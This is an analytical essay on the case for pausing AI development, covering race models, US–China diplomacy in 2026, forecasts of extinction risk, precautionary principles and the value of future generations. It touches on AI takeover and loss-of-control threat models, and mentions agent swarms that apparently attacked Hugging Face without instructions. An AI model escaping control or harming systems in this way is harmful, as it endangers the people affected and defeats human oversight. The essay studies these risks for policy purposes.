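In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, made the stronger claim that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilization. Part of its evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same idea independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. Mechanize expects AI agents that replace workers to arrive even if a particular company chooses to build tools that help workers instead.

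Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, summed this up as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them" and replied in *Technocalvinism* that people can still develop some technologies ahead of others. *Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technodeterminist who shares much of Mechanize's outlook, points out that Mechanize's essay argues at length that technology determines what societies become, but gives only a paragraph and a half, without evidence, to the claim that an automated world will be very good.

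Even if superintelligence is certain to arrive, a delay reduces the risk as long as researchers can make it safer each year. To rule that out, Mechanize would have to show that nobody can change the date or the safety of the technology, which is much harder than showing that it will exist some day.

People could also stop AI more easily than they could have stopped the telephone. Bell and Gray each needed little more than a workshop, while the most capable AI models need huge data centers full of advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on those chips. A few governments acting together could therefore slow AI considerably, at least until developers need far fewer chips.

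### A leader and a rival one year behind

Suppose a leading company can launch a superintelligence today with a 5 percent risk of killing everyone. Its only rival will be ready in a year, with a system that carries a 10 percent risk. Suppose also that if the first launch goes well, the company that launched first can prevent anyone else from launching a dangerous system.

If the leader launches now, the risk is 5 percent. If it pauses for longer than a year, the rival launches first and the risk is 10 percent. The pause gives everyone one more year before the launch, but it adds 5 percentage points of risk, or 410 million expected deaths. Since the pause doubles the risk, r is −1.

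If the leader pauses for only eleven months, it still launches first. Lowering the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 4 percent through safety work in that time would make the pause worthwhile, because even a full year's delay has to lower the risk by only 0.76 percentage points, assuming AI would prevent every death.

If both companies' systems carry a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, a year-long pause by the leader alone forgoes a year of benefits without reducing the danger. But if the rival also pauses, and the leader's risk falls to 3 percent, the pause reduces the risk by 2 percentage points.

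| Situation | Risk if the leader launches now | Risk if the leader pauses |
|---|---|---|
| The first launch prevents the second, and the rival's risk is 10% | 5% | 10% |
| The first launch prevents the second, and the rival's risk is 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The rival pauses too, and safety work lowers the leader's risk to 3% | 5% | 3% |
| The first launch doesn't prevent the second, and a leader that pauses never launches | 14.5% | 10% |

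In the last row, the winner can no longer stop others from launching. Humanity then has to survive both launches, and the chance that at least one of them kills everyone is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5 percent. If the leader stays out, the risk is just the rival's 10 percent. So when the leader can't stop the rival, "they will build it anyway" is no reason to build it too, because a second system only adds to the danger. With these numbers, launching first lowers the total risk only if it has more than about a 47 percent chance of preventing the rival's launch.

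People who argue that the careful developer must win therefore need to explain how winning would stop the others. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post by CA23 (2026), suggests that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. Anthropic would then use its lead for alignment research and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else's AI. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month, far short of the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

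Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy differently, as a "Race to the Top" in which the company sets an example and rivals copy it to attract employees and customers. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. If so, the strategy depends on restraint changing what rivals do, so it can't work if the fourth premise is true.

### Why competitors cut corners

The worked example gives each company a fixed risk, but developers in a close race may take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice.

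In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's s, so disaster is certain if the winner's s is 0 and there is no risk if it is 1.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

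The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. If the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses

s = μ / (n × e)

or 1 if this is more than 1. A team that cuts its safety slightly wins more often, but its victories are less safe. The more rivals it has, the less often it wins, so the less it loses by making its own victory dangerous. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If enmity between the two teams falls to one half, both choose full safety and the danger disappears.

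When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is

s = (leader's capability − runner-up's capability) / e

again up to a limit of 1. A leader that is far ahead can afford precautions. In a close race, each team can see that a small cut in safety might be enough to win, so each undercuts the other until there is almost nothing left to cut. With μ and e equal to 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five, higher than when they know nothing. *Racing to the precipice* calls this effect of information surprising.

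The model supports optimists who say that a careful leader should protect its lead. It also gives a reason not to treat a rival's carelessness as fixed, since less enmity between teams makes every team safer. But teams in the model can't make agreements or choose not to build AI, so it can't be used to show that agreements fail.

In the model, the dangerous information is about capability, not precautions. The teams cannot learn what precautions their rivals are taking before they choose. Outside evaluators could reassure each company that its rivals are keeping their safety promises, but to avoid the problem the model describes, they would have to do this without revealing how close the race is.

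### The argument about China

In Washington, the rival is usually China. Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, reported on 13 September that Speaker Johnson told CNN "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI. Two days later, Johnson ruled out a moratorium for the same reason and said AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

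These two positions are hard to combine. If American companies slow down by choice, China gains as much time as it would if a law had forced them to. Johnson's objection therefore applies to self-regulation too, unless it slows nobody down, and competition makes companies reluctant to accept any measure that would slow them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing as a warning. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result.

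How long America could hold back without losing its lead depends on how far behind China is. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies were "probably many years behind" in building their own chips, as quoted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If so, the premise that rivals will take little longer looks weak for China, at least while export controls hold. But America's lead in chips may not give it an equal lead in models, because Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, which Washington has begun to restrict, and can train their models on the answers of American ones.

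Anthropic has argued for tighter export controls in a post that describes two futures for 2028, one in which America has defended its advantage in computing power and one in which it has let China catch up. Anthropic thinks the United States is more likely to engage China successfully on safety if it keeps its advantage. The race model supports part of this, since a larger lead leaves more room for precautions. However, a government that can't buy the best chips may see a proposal to slow down as a way to keep it behind. Export controls could therefore increase both the lead and the enmity, and the model alone isn't enough to determine which matters more.

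Many proposed safety rules would hardly affect the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that outside audits and checks on the location of chips might cost another 1 percent. If that made progress 1 percent slower, a year's work would take less than four extra days. The post also points out that most people who want to pause AI want a mutual pause. Even Pause AI, which it describes as the most extreme such organization, primarily wants an international treaty that China would also sign. Johnson's argument is good against an American halt that China ignores, but it applies to a treaty that binds both countries only if China would cheat.

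### Safety from second place

Companies make a similar argument about each other. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a list of statements about Anthropic, compiled by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, that includes "you can't do safety from second place". A company with weaker models has less money for research, less influence over laws and less access to the systems most worth studying.

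Amodei's position is milder. In November he wrote that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. He also admitted that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If a company can do useful safety work from second place, it has a weaker justification for racing to lead, because it has to weigh the extra influence it would gain against the acceleration it would cause.

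In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's example leads rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. Someone who thinks those practices are nearly good enough could reach the opposite conclusion from the same facts.

### What companies and governments arranged in 2026

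The executives who endorsed Amodei's essay in September accepted that acting alone has limits. Sharma (2026) reported in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Hassabis had already proposed an industry-wide body to test the most capable models before release. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, and said they were the key to verifying any promise about pace. He warned that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

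By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Amodei then proposed that Congress require them, along with risk assessments, audits, limits on pace, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law binding every American company would remove their fear of losing to domestic rivals, but they would still fear losing to China.

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts they published in late September. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised the next exchange by November, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

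On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

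The military agreement is weaker than it sounds. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included it, and TechRadar noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. The dispute over chips remained open. The two leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

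Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel limits how capable a model may become. On the day he met Xi, Trump told other leaders that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes the speech and describes Xi's calls for cooperation, which are mostly about sharing open models with developing countries. That sharing could spread AI faster. The incident channel could still be useful. If a swarm of AI agents accidentally attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick American warning might keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an act of war.

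### Technologies that people have left alone

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Katja Grace asked why few people in AI discussed slowing it down. She observed that people who fear a machine that will take over the world may respond by trying to build a harmless one first. She thought that stopping anyone from building the dangerous machine deserved at least as much consideration.

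To show that restraint is possible, Grace listed technologies that people had limited or left undeveloped, including human cloning, the genetic engineering of people and geoengineering. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and had cloned monkeys by 2018, yet nobody is known to have produced a cloned baby, even though American federal law doesn't forbid it. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos and twin girls were born in 2018, a Chinese court sent him to prison, though China could have treated his work as a lead over other countries.

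A determinist can answer that countries gave up little. A cloned child takes decades to grow up and gives its country no obvious advantage, while AI already earns money and helps armies. Grace's examples refute the claim that people always build whatever they can, but they don't show that rivals will give up something that brings quick power.

Biological weapons are a closer but less comforting comparison. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 but secretly expanded its program, and the treaty had no inspectors to detect the violation. The United States could accept that risk because it still had nuclear weapons. An American government that stopped developing AI might have no comparable deterrent, so it would need much better verification than the 1972 treaty provided.

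In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) also questioned whether the race is worth winning. In an ordinary arms race, one side can win by pulling ahead, but Grace pointed out that the AI itself may win this one. This changes the case for racing only if losing control is likely. If the first system carries a 5 percent risk of loss of control and would otherwise give its owner control of the world, a government may still prefer taking that risk itself to letting an enemy take it.

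### A prediction that helps to make itself true

Some critics argue that people who call the AI race unstoppable help make it so. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement as part of a story that serves the industry. VOA reported that in November 2026 Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned that AI researchers would have to leave their "default path" if people were to keep control of superintelligence.

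The worked example shows how such a prediction could fulfill itself. If the leader and the rival both pause, the risk is 3 percent. If the leader pauses alone for too long, it is 10 percent, and if the leader launches now, it is 5 percent. Let a be the chance that the rival will pause too. Pausing is safer for the leader if

3 × a + 10 × (1 − a) < 5

which means that a has to be above about 71 percent. A leader who puts it at 60 percent will launch, and a rival that expects this has little reason to slow down. Public statements that nobody will ever stop lower everyone's estimate of a, including that of people who would have stopped.

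A prediction that a rival will race can be self-fulfilling and still be right, if the rival would have raced anyway. Xi's government presumably has its own reasons to want advanced AI. But expectations did shift among American companies. After Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would accept them too. This is evidence that restraint can change what rivals do, although accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than a long pause.

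A leader with a year's advantage can also stop for three months and watch whether its rival stops too. If the rival carries on, the leader can resume with nine months of its lead left. If the lead is less than a month, as CA23 expects, the leader would need to know almost immediately whether the rival had stopped, so the evaluators would have to be inside the rival's offices before the pause began.

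## How much weight the worst case deserves

Critics complain that many optimists decide the chance of extinction is low and therefore ignore it. These critics argue that people should act on a smaller chance of extinction than of lesser harms, because the loss would be so much greater.

### A lower bar for a bigger disaster

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that the more damage a failure could do, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Huw Price, a philosopher who helped run two Cambridge centers that study such risks, wanted a slogan for this point as memorable as "correlation is not causation", and offered his title. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm.

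His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose explosion in January 1986 killed its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets had warned that the seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster per launch, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttle program's 135 flights ended in disaster.

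Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. This standard is hard to apply because airlines make more than 36 million flights a year, so even at that rate they have several serious accidents annually, while humanity could not recover from extinction. The standard also leaves out what people would lose by waiting for AI that safe.

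Price is more convincing about the burden of proof. In a criminal trial the prosecution has the heavier burden, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction is much worse than wrongly investigating one, so he puts the heavier burden on people who want to set the risk aside, the reverse of More's rule. But taking a risk seriously requires little sacrifice, and a pause requires far more, so a pause needs better evidence.

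Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who has chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, makes a similar demand. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he asks for very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about, and finds that his opponents often offer intuitions instead. He also argues that doubling life expectancy would not be worth much if it brought a risk of everyone dying. In Jones's model, though, doubling life expectancy justifies a 25 percent risk of extinction, so Bengio's argument holds only if the risk is higher than that or if extinction deserves more weight than Jones's planner gives it.

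### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

Some optimists reply that nobody knows p well enough to base a policy on it. Narayanan and Kapoor made this case in July 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They don't mind forecasters publishing guesses. They object to governments limiting people's freedom because of those guesses, since a government has to justify its actions to people who disagree. (Häggström's argument about consent makes a similar demand of companies that impose the risk.)

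An insurer can justify an estimate of a driver's risk by looking at similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for extinction by AI. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to a large one because physics connects the two, but no theory does this for AI. Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore depend on personal judgment, and people's judgments differ enormously. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

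| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants spent months arguing and could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

Forecasters' past accuracy can't show whose estimates of remote risks to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell from their scores which was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Forecasters could therefore exaggerate remote dangers without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this happens with AI, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers.

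Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objects mainly to the assumption that the people who build AI must know best, and less to the numbers. Price would listen to experts but admits that the shuttle engineers had a much closer connection to the part that failed than AI researchers have to a system nobody has built.

This is a strong case against treating 3 percent as a measurement, but a weaker one against restriction, because the low estimates have no better support. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for present systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably raise the risk of extinction. One of their readers pointed out that this is a confident prediction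 of the kind they think nobody can make.

The uncertainty matters more for some policies than for others. If AI would prevent every death, a one-year pause has to lower the risk by 0.76 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is about 6 percent of the risk at the experts' upper quartile and about 25 percent at their median. It is more than the whole risk at the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent, so the case for the pause depends on which forecasters are right. Audits that slow AI by four days a year have to lower the risk by only about 0.008 points for each year of work, so they are worthwhile even at the superforecasters' median if they remove a fortieth of the risk.

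Narayanan and Kapoor accept policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they made reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that existential threats were valid to worry about and that he was glad people were studying them. But he and Kapoor still list the 2024 essay among their foundational work in *At a glance*. A slowdown would give researchers some of the time they need to reduce the uncertainty.

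### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's starship

The economist Tyler Cowen concludes from our ignorance about AI's future that we should "take the plunge." In his 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he recommended "radical agnosticism." Nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, so he considers every specific future, including extinction, a distant possibility. He also thinks long arguments about AI make people too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than a functioning world.

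Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what it was going to do, but that would hardly be a reason to relax.

Alexander looked for a better argument in Cowen's post and considered three possible ones. The first is that extinction is unlikely because no invention has ever caused it. But more intelligent human species have replaced less intelligent ones, which suggests the opposite, and history doesn't show which comparison to use. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures and so has a 1 percent chance. By that reasoning, anyone could make the starship safer by thinking of more things the aliens might want. The third is that people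 should assume there is no danger until somebody proves there is. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet done a study.

Alexander shows that ignorance is not evidence of safety, but his own rule, that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, doesn't work either. It gives the aliens a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, a 50 percent chance of only wanting uranium and a 50 percent chance of being missionaries, which adds up to more than 100 percent. His estimate that AI has a 33 percent chance of causing extinction therefore has to rest on arguments about AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen* wrote, more accurately, that uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

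Cowen also made an argument that Alexander didn't address. He thought the long calm most living Americans had known, with little war at home and no radical new technology, was ending anyway, so holding AI back would not preserve it. People would face an unpredictable future without AI's possible help against other dangers. The comparison should include those dangers, but if nobody can foresee what AI will do, we can't predict that it will reduce them.

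### Pascal's mugging

Optimists also object that if a large enough loss can make up for any probability, however low, whoever tells the most frightening story gets to set policy. The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named in 2007 and Bostrom retold in 2009. A mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying. But however small a chance Pascal gives the promise of being kept, the mugger can offer a larger reward, until the expected value of handing over the wallet exceeds the value of the wallet.

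Some supporters of a pause invite this objection. In the comments on *Wizards and prophets of AI*, one reader wrote that a chance of AI killing everyone was reason enough to pause. Another asked whether a chance of one in a million would be enough, or one in a trillion.

Bengio answers that the probabilities aren't tiny. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction-level harm. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such surveys, partly because the researchers who reply may be unrepresentative. But even Bates, who argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages exaggerate the danger, put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent.

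A 1 percent risk isn't tiny by the standards people use elsewhere. It is roughly the risk the shuttle engineers feared, and nobody would accuse a passenger of falling for Pascal's mugger for refusing to board an airliner with a 1 percent chance of crashing.

People don't agree on how unlikely a danger must be before they may ignore it, but the mugging works only if L has no limit. If only the 8.2 billion people now alive count, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,200 expected deaths, which is serious but doesn't outweigh everything else. A one-in-a-trillion chance amounts to less than a hundredth of one death. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a 1 percent risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications for policy, without appealing to infinite losses, so their objection to the 1 percent figure must be that it is unfounded.

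The objection is stronger against small efforts than against large ones, because it depends on the chance that an action makes the difference, p × r. If p is 1 percent and a law removes a thousandth of the danger, the law has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving humanity. That still saves 82,000 lives in expectation, so a government can reasonably pay for it. One person's donation might have a one in a trillion chance, and someone who gives up everything for that chance because trillions of people might live later is much closer to Pascal's position.

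### Where precaution should stop

Even if the danger is real, it may be hard to say when people have done enough about it. *The Black Hole Challenge* (Munthe, 2019) examines this problem. Munthe uses "price of precaution" to mean the expense of researching a danger, any new risks the research creates, and the benefits it delays. Normally, deciding eventually becomes more important than learning more. But if the danger is extinction, more research always seems worth that price, until it has used up all of society's resources.

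Christian Munthe, a Swedish philosopher, asked why people who fear such remote disasters don't also go to mass, in case hell exists. Häggström replied that the evidence for hell is much worse, and that he wanted only a moderate effort against existential risks. Munthe answered that the reasoning used to show these risks are urgent gives no grounds for stopping at a moderate effort.

Munthe proposes two ways to set a limit. One is to look for an option that is good enough. Suppose a government has ten options for a new technology, ranging from using it immediately to never using it, with increasing amounts of research in between. If the sixth option is good enough, doing less research is irresponsible and doing more is hard to justify. How much risk people should accept also depends on how they live now. If everyone already lived to 300, hardly any risk would be worth taking to reach 400,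 but a patient with an untreatable disease may reasonably accept a poorly tested drug. Munthe can't say exactly what makes an option good enough, and optimists and their critics would disagree about it. Bostrom compares people today to a patient with severe heart disease, while someone who thinks a normal human life is good enough would compare them to a healthy person volunteering for surgery.

The other way, which Munthe slightly prefers, is to fix the end point in advance. People are reluctant to start a project with no clear end, and once they have started, they tend to find reasons to continue. Even a somewhat arbitrary end point can prevent both mistakes. A pause with an expiry date, or with agreed conditions for ending it, follows this advice.

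Munthe's problem is less serious for deciding how long to delay than for deciding how much to spend. In Bostrom's and Binder's timing models, waiting another year eventually does more harm than good, even if the only goal is to prevent extinction.

The precautionary principle may also fail to prompt action. Häggström warned against judging each new model separately, and Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, finds that the principle doesn't rule this out. Suppose a government acts only on risks of at least 1 percent, and companies release 200 models that each carry a 0.01 percent risk of extinction. The government would approve every model, although together they carry a risk of about 2 percent. It would act if it judged them together, but Vredenburgh expects politicians to think in the shorter term. More's requirement of a "significant probability" has the same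 weakness. The decision rule avoids this problem because it counts each 0.01 percent risk in full, as 820,000 expected deaths.

### When the worst case may decide

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), asked when people may let the worst case settle the matter. The rule he defends is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. As a general rule it is absurd, since nobody who followed it would cross a street for a better job. Gardiner, adapting conditions from John Rawls, would use it only if

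1. people don't know the probabilities, or have good reason to distrust them;
2. they care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
3. the other options could turn out in ways they can't accept;
4. the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is the best argument that AI meets the first condition. An optimist who uses it to dismiss the estimates therefore strengthens the case for maximin, unless AI fails to meet one of the other conditions.

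Most optimists would deny the second condition. Grace calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule", but Andreessen and Bostrom think caution could result in millions of preventable deaths a year. Jones's model supports them on medical benefits, but on financial benefits only if utility is close to logarithmic. Whether the condition is met also depends on the restriction. Audits that delay AI by a few days sacrifice almost nothing, so they come close to meeting it, but a permanent ban doesn't.

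Extinction is unacceptable, so AI meets the third condition. But maximin favors the cautious option only if its worst case is better, and a pause may not meet that test. If one country pauses and a more careless rival carries on, extinction is still possible. Maximin then gives no reason to choose pausing over racing, and people have to return to the probabilities they distrust. A treaty that bound everyone would have a better worst case, unless it failed or led to something almost as bad, such as a permanent tyranny.

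The fourth condition rules out cases like Pascal's mugger. Whether AI meets it is essentially the same dispute as the one about p. The July attack on Hugging Face makes it realistic that a swarm of agents could do serious damage without instructions. It is weaker evidence that superintelligence could kill everyone, a claim that Dan Williams, for one, finds unpersuasive. The Irish Times column argues that a slowdown is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain, so its case depends only on the more modest fear of serious damage.

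Cass Sunstein, who attacked the strong precautionary principle, later defended a narrower one for catastrophes in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argues that governments should take special measures against a catastrophic risk even if they can't reliably estimate its probability, much as people buy insurance. But he wants them to consider the losses and new risks those measures would cause. His principle suits AI better than Gardiner's test because it doesn't require the benefits of AI to be unimportant. It easily justifies using outside evaluators. Supporters of a long pause would have to show that the protection is worth the loss, and the principle provides no formula for deciding that.

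### Counting future generations

L is far larger if it includes everyone who might live later. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that if humanity could settle the neighboring galaxies, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. He still concluded that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years, or 1 percent of that time.

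A reader who commented on *Wizards and prophets of AI* considered a 50-year wait that would cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. He would probably take the 1 percent risk instead, because so many people would die during the wait. He is right if only living people count. Fifty years of deaths at today's rate equal 38 percent of the world's population. Even if AI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, the wait would have to lower the risk by 3.8 percentage points to be worthwhile, and it lowers it by 0.9. Bostrom's 2003 calculation, which also counts future people, implies that a 0.9-point reduction would justify waiting 9 million years.

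The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), objects that surviving this century is worth so much only if humanity also survives the centuries after it. Let r here be the risk of extinction in each century, and v the value of a century of human life. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of the future from then on is

v + (1 − r) × v + (1 − r)² × v + … = v / r

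(This counts the century people have just survived.) Preventing a share f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, so it is worth

f × r × (v / r) = f × v

If humanity faces the same risk in every century, removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of life, however high the risk is. People who expect great danger in every century therefore have less reason to think that surviving this one is astronomically valuable, because a later danger will probably wipe humanity out soon anyway.

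The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall nearly to zero. Thorstad doubts that it will fall far enough. But optimists often promise that superintelligence would protect people from pandemics, wars and other disasters. If they are right, a safe launch would end the time of perils, which makes a failed launch far worse because it would forfeit an enormous future.

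Thorstad raises other objections in *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*. Some calculations assume that today's precautions can lower the risk permanently, but later generations would have to keep it low themselves. Others assume that the population will grow to fill the available space, although birth rates are falling in much of the world.

His arguments greatly reduce Bostrom's number but still leave a case for delay. If the risk stays at 10 percent a century, humanity can expect about a thousand more years, so lowering the risk from AI by one percentage point is worth ten years of delay instead of 10 million. Even if the year spent waiting were worth nothing, a one-year delay would then break even by lowering AI risk by 0.1 points. If only people alive today count and AI would prevent every death, a one-year delay has to lower the risk by 0.76 points to break even.
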